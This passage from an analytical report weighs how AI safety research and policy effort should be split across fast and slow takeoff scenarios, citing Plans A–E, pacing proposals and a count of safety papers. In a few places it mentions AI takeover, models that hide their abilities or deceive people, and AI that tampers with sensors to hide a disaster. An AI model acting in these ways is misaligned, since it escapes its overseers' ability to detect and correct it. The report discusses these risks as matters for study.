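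Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover is 1.3 to 1.5 times as valuable in the middle period. If Levin's weights leave out the value of the future, including this estimate would reduce the early advantage from 3 to about 2. The two analyses therefore agree fairly well about direct workers and disagree mainly about how quickly leverage declines. Delaney listed considerations on both sides, leaned slightly toward short timelines, and suggested acting as if AI would arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's forecast.

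### Plans for different amounts of political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, also prioritized cases near the middle. The plans range from Plan A, for the most political will, to an added Plan E, for the least.

| Plan | Who takes the risk seriously | Time available for extra safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, which cooperate closely | About 10 years |
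| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, and concluded that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D. This fits with putting effort where it can still change the outcome, but the recommendation also depends on how likely Greenblatt thought each plan was. Plan A leaves little risk to remove and needs much cooperation. Plan E leaves far more risk to remove, but a new safety method would achieve little if no company wanted to use it, so Greenblatt thought the priority there was creating political will.

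The order of the plans reflects how much delay people are willing to accept for the sake of safety, not how fast takeoff is. Plan A involves a slow takeoff, but only because governments choose one. A small team with little support could face a takeoff of any length. The same delay also achieves more in some takeoffs than in others.

In MIRI's dialogue, a security expert estimates that a new kind of secure system takes at least 50% longer to build than an insecure one, or two years longer if that is less, and calls even this very optimistic. If the same were true of superintelligence, Plan C's lead of 2 to 9 months would roughly cover the extra time needed in a takeoff that would otherwise last 4 to 18 months. That range includes the longer fast takeoffs and the shortest intermediate ones. In a three-year takeoff, the leading company would need a lead of about a year and a half, which it could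 probably get only with a government's help, as in Plan B.

Greenblatt has not given up on the most ambitious option, Plan A. He is one of the people behind a 2026 proposal of the same name, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the proposal as a verified deal between the US and China that would ban rapid intelligence explosions and delay superintelligence until around 2040.

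## Is research drawn to slow-takeoff assumptions because they are easier to study?

The comparisons so far assume that people choose projects for the good they expect to do. But researchers may choose what they know how to study, and so prepare for a slower takeoff without deciding to. This would be an example of the streetlight effect, named after a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

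Existing models are the easiest systems for AI safety researchers to study. A researcher can test an idea on one and have results within weeks, whereas nobody can experiment on a superintelligence. Reviewers can check the results, and funders can see what their money bought. But the results are informative about future systems only if those systems resemble present ones. A slower takeoff makes this less of a problem, because researchers can repeat the experiment on each new model.

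Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety method has a 90% chance of still working after each major improvement in AI, and that takeoff involves six of them. The chance that it still works after all six is 53%. In a six-year takeoff, researchers could notice the first failure and spend months repairing the method. In a three-month takeoff, they would mostly have to hope that it kept working. The same experiment is therefore worth more if takeoff is slower, which gives people whose careers depend on experiments a motive to expect a slow takeoff.

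### The charge against the field

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, accused most AI safety researchers of searching under the streetlight, meaning that they choose problems because they are easy to study. He left the full argument to older posts, which he linked, and tried to explain how the field had got into this state.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, each with a few months to work on a problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it actually knows. She comes to understand why it is hard, realizes that she has made no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob chooses debate between AI systems, gets small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. His results are easy to see, even though nobody can easily measure whether they make a catastrophe less likely. Over time, most of the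 people left in the field are doing what is easy. Wentworth accepts that the easy work could still turn out to be the right work.

Companies may choose among views of safety in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first will tend to adopt whichever expert's view is easiest to reconcile with racing.

Wentworth also thinks that individual researchers avoid hard problems. His third researcher, Carol, notices that an AI able to tamper with its sensors could hide a disaster, which would leave its developers with no feedback to learn from. She briefly wonders whether they could manage without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to an easier problem. She justifies this afterwards, perhaps by saying that her work will help to align near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem.

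This argument is about difficulty and does not depend on takeoff speed. Nate Soares of MIRI connects it to speed in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly start to generalize far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He reviewed about ten plans for safe AI and found that most either avoided this problem or assumed it would not arise. Several relied on the assumption that an AI gains its abilities slowly through training, so that developers can correct its goals at the same pace.

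One plan was to train a second system to read the AI's thoughts. Soares compared this to imagined scientists scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex and make good progress as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools that could decode images are of little use for reading its thoughts about topology. Soares warned that he had probably misrepresented some of the plans. He supported interpretability work, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, but doubted that it would solve the hard part.

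If he is right, typical safety research is worth less in a fast takeoff, but the rare research that prepares for a sudden jump is worth more. The earlier figure of 2.7 for the relative value of extra fast-takeoff work was based on 30% of today's research staying relevant at either speed. If only 10% of a typical experiment stays relevant in a fast takeoff, the figure falls to 0.9. But if only a quarter of the 25,000 researcher-years counted as useful in a fast takeoff really are, relevant work is much scarcer, and an extra unit of it is worth about 11 times as much as slower-takeoff work.

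Researchers may also choose experiments because they already expect smooth progress. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit (2022) described intuitions about whether progress is continuous as one of a few main sources of disagreement in AI safety. He guessed that these intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from observations of AI, so a single new result rarely changes them. Someone who expects continuity expects intermediate systems, such as an AI that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Regular tests for deception then look worthwhile, because they should catch the first clumsy attempts. These tests seem much less useful to someone who expects a jump.

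But continuous progress alone does not make today's experiments useful. A commenter asked Kulveit about an AI that goes from preschool level to superintelligence in 24 hours of training. Its progress would be continuous, but nobody would have time to learn from the stages in between. Kulveit replied that developers with good monitoring could stop the training partway. Another commenter pointed out that the AI might pretend to level off near human ability until it had far surpassed humans.

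### What researchers study and believe

Nobody has measured how much ease of study affects researchers' assumptions about takeoff. The evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns what researchers study rather than what they believe.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva wanted to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, but the counts also show what safety researchers work on. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics and about 1% on studies of people. The table lists some of the topics.

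| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its failures | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | Use AI to help supervise AI | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of goal-directed systems | 37 | 1.7% |
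| Scheming and deception | Look for models that mislead people | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Test whether a model could do serious harm | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 2 | 0.1% |

Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, accounted for 6 safety papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% over that period because the total grew 38-fold, from 34.

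Wentworth's selection model would predict this pattern, but so would simpler explanations. Chatbots gave researchers something new to study and companies a reason to pay for it. One commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* blamed MIRI, which pioneered agent foundations and then "essentially declared defeat". Many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed.

Researchers can study deception and control on existing models, yet both topics are even rarer in the table than theory, which the streetlight explanation doesn't easily account for. One reason may be that much of the field's work doesn't appear in conference papers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers on testing models' capabilities, three times as many as Silva found on dangerous-capability tests in six years, though the review's category is broader.

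A researcher's topic is a poor guide to their beliefs about takeoff. Interpretability research might help at any takeoff speed, and someone who expects a slow takeoff may not favor experiments. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, an introduction to the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, recommends that people who expect a slow takeoff focus more on governance and institutions, and that those who expect a fast one work on the difficult technical questions.

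Assumptions about takeoff are occasionally explicit. The *Shallow Review* has an entry on steering, which changes a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. The reasoning given for this work assumes that "things are generally smooth", that language models might scale to human-level AI, and that deceiving people is hard for models without practice. The *Shallow Review* says the work targets the average case, which is reasonable for improving a product but less so for preparing for a sudden jump.

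A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found a similar gap. None of the sampled papers on interpretability or on training with human ratings tested a worst case, and no paper in the pilot had independent verification. The pilot is only weak evidence because it is smaller than the planned full study, which is meant to cover at least 30 papers.

Researchers' stated beliefs do not fit the streetlight explanation well. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path from existing systems to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more skeptical of explosive growth. If working with existing models made people expect slow progress, the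 company researchers should have been more skeptical than the academics, since they have access to the best models.

This is weak evidence too. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and seven of them worked at leading AI companies at the time. Someone can see a clear path to automated research and still expect it to lead to a slow takeoff. Some interviewees also noted that believers tend to join AI companies, and that these companies need to impress investors.

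Better evidence would not be hard to collect. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports responses from about 125 alignment researchers. A survey of that size could ask researchers how long they expect takeoff to last, what they expected before they chose their specialty, and what they would study if they never had to publish. Comparing the proposals funders accept with the ones they reject would show whether measurable projects have an advantage, whereas calls for proposals show only what funders ask for.

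### Reasons to study today's models

Today's models may be the ones that start the takeoff. Anthropic's AI already does part of the company's research with little supervision, and one company researcher told Field and colleagues that a model "really good at coding" might need only a little more work to become superhuman at AI research. If the successors of Anthropic's AI take over the rest of its research, the first fully automated researchers will be close relatives of models we can study now. Testing whether such models sabotage experiments or hide their reasoning would then be research on fast takeoff.

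This reply is stronger for the beginning of takeoff than for the end, because automated researchers might replace today's designs within months. Byrnes expects a different design even at the start. People who study current models can answer that trustworthy early systems would help align later ones. Wentworth lists this hope among the common rationalizations, and it also depends on checking the AI systems' research, a problem discussed earlier.

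Theory without feedback also has a poor record in AI. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, wrote that nearly all progress in deep learning had been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and expected the same of alignment. Even in Wentworth's example, the researcher who takes on the hard problem gets nowhere. One reviewer of his post thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is choosing problems people can make progress on.

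The drunk man who looks for his keys under the streetlight is foolish because he knows he lost them in the park, but nobody knows where the solution to alignment is. Suppose he didn't know where his keys were either. There is a 20% chance that they are under the streetlight, where he would find them half the time, and an 80% chance that they are in the park, where he would find them 5% of the time. His chance of success is 10% under the light and 4% in the park, so he should start under the light. But once a hundred people have looked there and found nothing, the next one should try the park.

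The reviewer also repeated a point by Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, that most work in many fields is bad but a few people do good work anyway. If so, the share of researchers doing easy work matters less than whether enough people work on the hard problems. Eight conference papers a year on agent foundations is not many, even if much theory appears elsewhere.

### Theorists may have had their own bias

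Early theorists had no highly capable models to experiment on, so they studied what they could analyze with pencil and paper. An idealized agent with a fixed goal has no training history, weaker predecessors or competitors, so a theory of such agents leaves out most of what might make a takeoff gradual. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, older arguments about AI risk centered on an ultra-fast intelligence explosion in a single "seed AI", and later ones were less confident that progress would be discontinuous.

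Theorists also had a motive to expect a jump, because a jump would make theory more useful and experiments on weaker systems less useful. Nobody has measured the effect of this motive or of the experimenters' corresponding one. Some theorists may have chosen theory because they already expected a jump, as Kulveit's account would suggest.

Social pressure could also push professors away from fast-takeoff work and company researchers toward it. Cotton-Barratt thought that people like concrete problems but fear looking foolish, and what looks foolish depends on the workplace. One interviewee said that academics who raise the possibility of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned losing funding. Leaders at the companies, by contrast, encouraged the discussion.

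Cotton-Barratt also worried about the field's reputation. If safety researchers loudly prepare for an early danger that does not arrive on schedule, people may ignore later warnings. Work on fast takeoff carries less of this risk if researchers don't predict a date for takeoff, because nobody can see that takeoff is slow until it has begun.

### A test for individual projects

Researchers who suspect they chose a project because it was easy to study can ask whether its result would still hold if AI became ten times as capable in a month. Capability has no standard unit, so they have to choose a measure that suits the project. For an AI agent, the measure might be the length of the tasks it can finish alone, which would grow from, say, one working day to two working weeks. The one-month period matters as much as the factor of ten because it leaves almost no time to repeat an experiment.

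Gao's post *takes on takeoff* lists several ways a sudden jump could defeat earlier research. For example, methods might stop working, and their earlier success might leave people with a false sense of security. The table applies the test to six kinds of project, and its last column is a judgment.

| Project | What the result depends on | After a tenfold rise in a month |
|---|---|---|
| A list of prompts that make one model misbehave | That model's particular weaknesses | Mostly useless |
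| An automated search for such prompts | Computing power to run it again | Old findings expire, but a new search might take only days |
| A tool that reads a model's concepts | The new model using similar concepts | Doubtful |
| AI that supervises slightly more capable AI | A small gap between the two | Fails, unless developers deliberately take smaller steps |
| A proof that a method works in a simplified setting | How closely the setting resembles reality | Still true, but possibly irrelevant |
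| Evidence that a common training method can produce deception | Developers still using that method | Still a good reason for caution |

A project that fails the test can still be worth doing, but the researcher should defend it as slower-takeoff work. Passing the test is not enough on its own, because a theory too vague to make predictions will survive any rise in capability, so it also helps to ask what observation would show that the result was wrong.

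Researchers can already run part of this test by taking safety methods that worked on 2024 models, applying them unchanged to the best open-weight models of late 2026, and counting how many still work. That would replace the invented 90% in the earlier example with a measured figure, though probably one too optimistic for a takeoff, because people can still mostly check these models' work.

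## What if safety effort can change the speed of takeoff?

A law, an agreement between companies or a decision to hold back a model might slow takeoff. Some work may therefore be valuable because it makes a fast takeoff less likely, even if it would be useless once one had begun. The comparisons so far leave out this benefit because they treat the chance of a fast takeoff as fixed.

This is why Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that technical researchers could assume a fast takeoff but people choosing a strategy could not. A better method of supervising AI hardly affects how fast AI improves, but strategic choices might. A strategist who assumes a fast takeoff places no value on preventing one. They argued that strategists should generally push for a slow takeoff whenever they can. In 2014 they thought the field had absorbed the advice about research, but perhaps not the advice about strategy.

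Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example was neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would be hard to understand and control, so anyone who takes a fast takeoff as given should oppose building it. But an AI that nobody can understand may also find it hard to redesign itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. They suggested that this might be reason enough to prefer the neuromorphic approach. Byrnes, who expects brain-like AI to take off extremely fast, would disagree. The right choice depends on how the design affects takeoff speed, and people who assume the speed in advance overlook that effect.

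### What moving the odds is worth

Let p be the chance of a fast takeoff, F the chance of a good outcome if takeoff is fast, and S the chance if it is slower. Then:

chance of a good outcome = p × F + (1 − p) × S

Research raises F or S and leaves p alone. Work that moves one percentage point of probability from fast to slower takeoff leaves F and S alone, and adds

0.01 × (S − F)

The value of the shift is therefore the difference in expected outcome between a slow takeoff and a fast one. In the earlier example, the risk of an AI takeover was 45% in a fast takeoff and 15% in a slower one, so F is 55% and S is 85%. With p at 40%, the chance of a good outcome is 73%. Lowering p to 39% raises that chance to 73.3%.

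An extra researcher-year aimed at fast takeoff added about 0.0006 percentage points to the chance of success in a fast takeoff. Since takeoff has a 40% chance of being fast, the overall gain is 0.00023 points. Shifting the odds of a fast takeoff by one percentage point is therefore worth about 1,300 researcher-years of such work. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model gives a similar answer if the only benefit of a slower takeoff is four times as much safety work. S − F is then 20 points, and the one-point shift is worth about 900 researcher-years.

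A campaign that employs 20 people for five years would do as much good as the same amount of research if it had a 1-in-13 chance of lowering p by one point. That is a low bar, but nobody has measured how much a year of political work changes the speed of takeoff. A campaign can also backfire and raise p. The calculation also assumes that a slower takeoff is safer.

| Assumption | Good outcome if fast | Good outcome if slower | Value of moving one point |
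|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | 55% | 85% | +0.30 |
| A fast takeoff is hopeless | 0% | 85% | +0.85 |
| The risk is 90% at every speed | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| People also gradually lose control in half of slower takeoffs that avoid an AI takeover, but in no fast ones | 55% | 43% | −0.13 |

People who think a fast takeoff would be hopeless have the most reason to try to prevent one. Their best chance would be to ignore fast takeoff in their technical research while working politically to prevent it. As before, the last row probably understates the danger of a fast takeoff, but it shows why someone worried about gradual disempowerment might not support slowing takeoff without other reforms.

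The chance of a deliberate slowdown also affects which research to do. The 25–55% range for a fast takeoff assumed that nobody slowed development on purpose. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) are likewise conditional on developers going as fast as technically feasible. A one-in-four chance of a slowdown that would prevent a fast takeoff lowers the central guess from 40% to 30%, which reduces the advantage of fast-takeoff research in the worked example from 2.7 to 1.7.

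### What people proposed in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signer, Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

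Such an option is valuable only if somebody uses it. If the tools had a one-in-ten chance of turning a fast takeoff into a slower one, they would lower p from 40% to 36%. Using the earlier figures, that would add 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from such weak models, and slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

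In November 2026, Amodei outlined a possible law that included a speed limit on AI improving AI, though he still called stopping development infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

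The length of the wait matters a lot. Suppose that a fast takeoff would last six months and involve six generations of models, that every company waits, and that each wait delays the next generation by its full length. Suppose also that 5,000 useful researcher-years of safety work are done during a fast takeoff, and that this amount grows in proportion to the takeoff's length. The last column uses Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model.

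| Wait for each generation | Length of takeoff | Safety work during takeoff | Gain in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 5,000 researcher-years | – |
| 14 days | About 9 months | 7,300 | About 1 point |
| 60 days | About 18 months | 15,000 | About 5 points |
| 90 days | About 24 months | 20,000 | About 7 points |

The longer waits push a fast takeoff past the one-year line and make it an intermediate one, but that alone does not make anyone safe, and the waits bring only a quarter to a third of the 20-point gain in the earlier calculation. The gains could also be smaller, because companies can use older models to keep developing the next one during the wait.

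They could be larger if the newest model did safety research during the wait. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes Anthropic's rule as barring research "aimed at improving future models". That seems to leave room for work on understanding and controlling existing ones. Models may already be useful for such work. In a test described by the blog Noahpinion, Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open safety problem and improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%.

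Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next generation of models from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Moving staff from capabilities to safety both adds safety work and removes some of the labor that speeds up AI.

Christiano's call for companies to stop improving their algorithms until their security is better is narrower but more immediate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thought the repairs would take at least months and possibly 6 to 12. He said "extremely unsophisticated" intruders had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He admitted that few people share his view. But even without a pause, by his argument, good security keeps a later slowdown possible,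 a benefit that the comparison of research projects left out.

The most ambitious proposal is Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario the project recommends rather than predicts. In it, the US–China deal described earlier comes in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, but *AI 2040* says it would otherwise have come in 2030. If such a deal would rule out a fast takeoff, raising its chance by one percentage point lowers p by 0.4 points, which is worth about 500 researcher-years in the worked example.

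Plan A would also change which research is useful. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists projects for other people to take up and notes that many of them matter only if something like the plan has already massively slowed the intelligence explosion. For a researcher who chooses one of those projects to have an impact, the political effort has to succeed as well as the research.

### How slowing down could backfire

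A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. The forum post *Slowing AI* points out that a company that uses its lead now won't have it later, when the models are more informative and an extra month would probably be more useful.

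The form of the slowdown also matters. A temporary ban on training runs above a fixed size holds back only the leaders, while more expensive chips slow everyone by about the same amount. In June, Anthropic supported a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). This objection is a reason to prefer industry-wide measures, and a reason for a company acting alone to save most of its lead for later.

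A pause may also delay takeoff but make it faster, because the supply of computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Suppose developers stop large training runs for two years while the supply of chips triples every year. When they resume, they can immediately use nine times as much computing power, and two years' worth of gains from larger training runs might arrive within months.

How serious this problem is depends on what people slow down. Under Amodei's waiting period, companies would keep training new models with the chips they had, so little unused computing power would build up. Plan A has a bigger problem because it holds back algorithms while computing power grows. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* launch post noted that an algorithmic breakthrough would then have a much larger effect than if the world had limited chips instead. Another commenter preferred limiting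 chips and thought that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Christiano's pause has the same problem in a milder form because it would last months rather than a decade.

### The 2023 case for moving quickly

Unused computing power was central to one argument for not slowing down at all. The 2023 post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, though neither of its writers fully accepted it. They agreed that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be best if both were possible, but they saw reasons to expect a slower takeoff if it came soon. The few leading companies were all Western and mostly willing to take AI risk seriously, so coordination would be easier than later. Less computing power was sitting unused, as Altman had argued. They also considered a month during takeoff more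 valuable than a month before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems and governments have something to respond to. A leading company might therefore make the world safer by using up the available computing power quickly.

One commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, though a company can choose to go faster. The commenter imagined two equally likely cases. If the technology itself leads to a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, going faster lowers the chance of survival from 1% to zero. If unused computing power is the main problem and alignment is only tricky, going faster raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival rises from 3% to 25%, so the commenter favored acceleration. But nearly all of that gain depends on the 50% figure, which is a guess.

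In other comments on the post, one person estimated that a six-month pause would leave about three months less time during takeoff, because computing power keeps growing while algorithms stand still. On that estimate, the pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than twice as much as a month before it. Another commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause gains six months before takeoff but loses the equivalent of 30.

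The same reasoning makes a much weaker case for speed in late 2026. If takeoff is about to begin, slowing down now adds the more valuable kind of time. Using up spare chips also gives little protection against a software feedback loop, which could speed up AI without any new chips. Someone who accepted the 2023 argument could therefore consistently support a waiting period today.

### Attention, publicity and motives

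An early slowdown might use up public attention as well as a company's lead. If governments make companies wait and nothing terrible happens, voters may be less patient next time, even if the wait prevented a disaster. *Slowing AI* does not discuss public patience, but argues that rules slowing dangerous AI now would mostly make similar rules more likely later. That seems right for rules that leave something behind, such as trained auditors or a way to measure progress, but less convincing for a one-off pause. There is too little experience to say which effect is larger, so people planning a pause should decide beforehand what it is meant to achieve.

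Cotton-Barratt and Ord worried that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI could backfire by encouraging people to build it. This was a better reason for silence in 2014 than it is now. According to Constantin, a day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini model. Such companies would learn little from another general warning, but they could still learn from a published technique that automates research better, so the concern now applies mostly to technical details.

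Critics also accuse the companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to serve their own interests. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has said that the companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He would rely on product liability instead of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Karpf (2026) supports regulation and thinks an unrestrained race invites the worst outcomes, but also notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race whose speed he wanted to limit.

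Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, and Anthropic has done so a little, but his advice doesn't stop a less careful rival from taking the lead. Amodei's plan also includes proposals that a company seeking protection would probably leave out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new rules should not shield companies from liability.

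Even so, the accusation affects the value of pacing. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) writes that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Distrust makes any slowdown less likely. Badly designed rules could also leave a few companies in control of the most powerful AI. If that lowered the chance of a good outcome in a slower takeoff from 85% to 70%, moving a percentage point of probability from fast to slow takeoff would be worth half as much. People with no stake in the companies are better placed to address both problems, so their work on pacing may be worth more than the same work by Anthropic, even if they recommend similar rules.

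## How should the field divide its effort across takeoff speeds?

Cotton-Barratt's formula shows where the next unit of work does the most good, but the field has many units to assign. Each unit spent on one kind of takeoff makes the next unit spent on it less valuable. The field should therefore start with the kind where work is most valuable, continue until work on another kind is equally valuable, and then divide further work so that the last unit does the same amount of good in every kind that gets any.

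### The equal-margins rule

With logarithmic returns, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of an extra unit is proportional to the probability of the scenario divided by the total work on it. Making that value equal everywhere gives a simple rule:

total work on each funded scenario = probability of the scenario × the same constant

A scenario that is twice as likely should get twice as much total work, including work done outside the field. That may not require twice as much of the field's budget. If others already do more than a scenario's share, the field should add nothing.

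Suppose that the field has 100 units to assign, with the odds and outside work in the table. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Fast | Intermediate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Relevant work by others | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Work the field should add** | **74** | **26** | **0** |
| Work the field should add if only 50 units of others' slow-takeoff work are relevant | 61 | 8 | 31 |

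There are 1,220 units in total. Slow takeoff's 30% share would be 366, but others already supply 1,000, so it gets nothing more. That leaves 220 units for the other two cases. Dividing them in the ratio 30 to 40 gives totals of 94 and 126, and subtracting others' work leaves 74 and 26 units to add.

The last row matters because outsiders may work mostly on faults that customers notice. If only 50 of their 1,000 units help with the problems that decide the outcome, the relevant total is 270 units. The shares are then 81, 108 and 81, so the field should add 61, 8 and 31. The field should add effort to slow takeoff only if fewer than about 94 of the outsiders' 1,000 units are relevant.

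Other beliefs change the split. With this report's central guesses of 40%, 40% and 20%, the original split becomes 90, 10 and 0. If there is a 50% chance that safety work can't help in a fast takeoff, its 30% probability counts as 15% and the split becomes 40, 60 and 0. With square-root returns, the split is 59, 41 and 0.

The field doesn't need to get the split exactly right. The next table shows what share of the maximum possible benefit each split of the 100 units would achieve.

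| Units for fast, intermediate and slow | If all of others' slow-takeoff work is relevant | If only 50 units are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 74, 26, 0 | 100% | 94% |
| 61, 8, 31 | 83% | 100% |
| 30, 40, 30 (in proportion to the odds) | 75% | 92% |
| 100, 0, 0 | 97% | 90% |
| 0, 100, 0 | 50% | 47% |
| 0, 0, 100 | 5% | 55% |

The largest loss comes from putting the whole budget where others are already doing plenty. Dividing it in proportion to the odds of each takeoff speed loses a quarter of the benefit in the first case because it ignores outside work. Putting everything into fast takeoff does surprisingly well, but only because this example assumes that others do so little there and that extra work can still help.

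### Why one person can specialize

A single researcher adds too little to change these totals, so they don't need to divide their own time the way the field does. In the example, the first unit of fast-takeoff work is worth nearly four times as much as the first unit of intermediate-takeoff work, which would outweigh most differences in skill. Once the field has reached the 74–26 split, an extra unit of either is worth the same, and people should do whichever they are better at.

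Cotton-Barratt similarly thought that the field might need a portfolio of separate efforts, rather than one strategy meant to handle every scenario well. An expert in the mathematics of AI supervision and an expert in Chinese politics will both get more done if each sticks to their own specialty.

Deadlines matter too, because someone who starts a five-year doctorate now will not finish before a takeoff in 2028, whereas an experienced lobbyist can start this month. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that most nontechnical AI safety workers' plans are unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic thinks these workers should probably try to get aggressive pacing or a pause within that time, by persuading AI companies or lobbying California's government. Jurkovic would make lobbying the federal government a priority if there were an incident roughly ten times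 as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

This advice is reasonable for the next person who asks, but it would be poor for the whole field to follow at once. California has a limited number of legislators, and the thousandth person to contact them would add little, so what each person should do depends on how many others have already taken the advice. Jurkovic would still have some people work on alignment and control, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

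### Hedges and work that helps at every speed

A hedge is a project that helps mainly if the main plan's assumptions turn out to be wrong, though people often use the word for any mixture of projects. For a field that spends most of its money on preparing for 2027, training junior officials for senior jobs in the 2030s is a hedge, since it does almost nothing for the main plan. The equal-margins rule also spreads effort across projects, but only because returns diminish. It would do so even for someone who cared only about the average result.

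Other work helps at every speed. Good security makes it harder to steal a model whether takeoff lasts six months or ten years. To lay the foundations for a pause, Jurkovic recommends that outside groups measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and companies' use of computing power. Those measurements would also help in a slower takeoff, which would give governments more time to use them. In the example, with the field's units split 74–26, a project that helps equally at all three speeds beats a specialized one if it is at least 48% as effective at each speed.

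But work that helps at every speed can't fully replace hedging between fast and slow takeoff. A field that did only such work might have nobody able to run a training program in 2035, or nobody ready to advise a company during a six-month takeoff.

The field could also benefit from hedging its funding against a fall in the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that another $40 billion a year in funding depended on two stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter quoted a 10% estimate from Anthropic's Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the large donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, as employees of the AI companies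 are.

If AI progress stalls, the field may therefore lose much of its money just as it learns that it needs to keep working for another decade. Another comment suggested that this might be fine because money would then be worth much less. That would be true if the danger had receded or others were doing the work. However, AI companies would also have less to spend on safety, and with less outside work being done, each remaining unit of it would be more valuable. A donor who wants to support a long program could sell some AI shares now and invest the money in something that doesn't depend on AI, though they would miss out on gains if the shares kept rising.

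### Spending now or later

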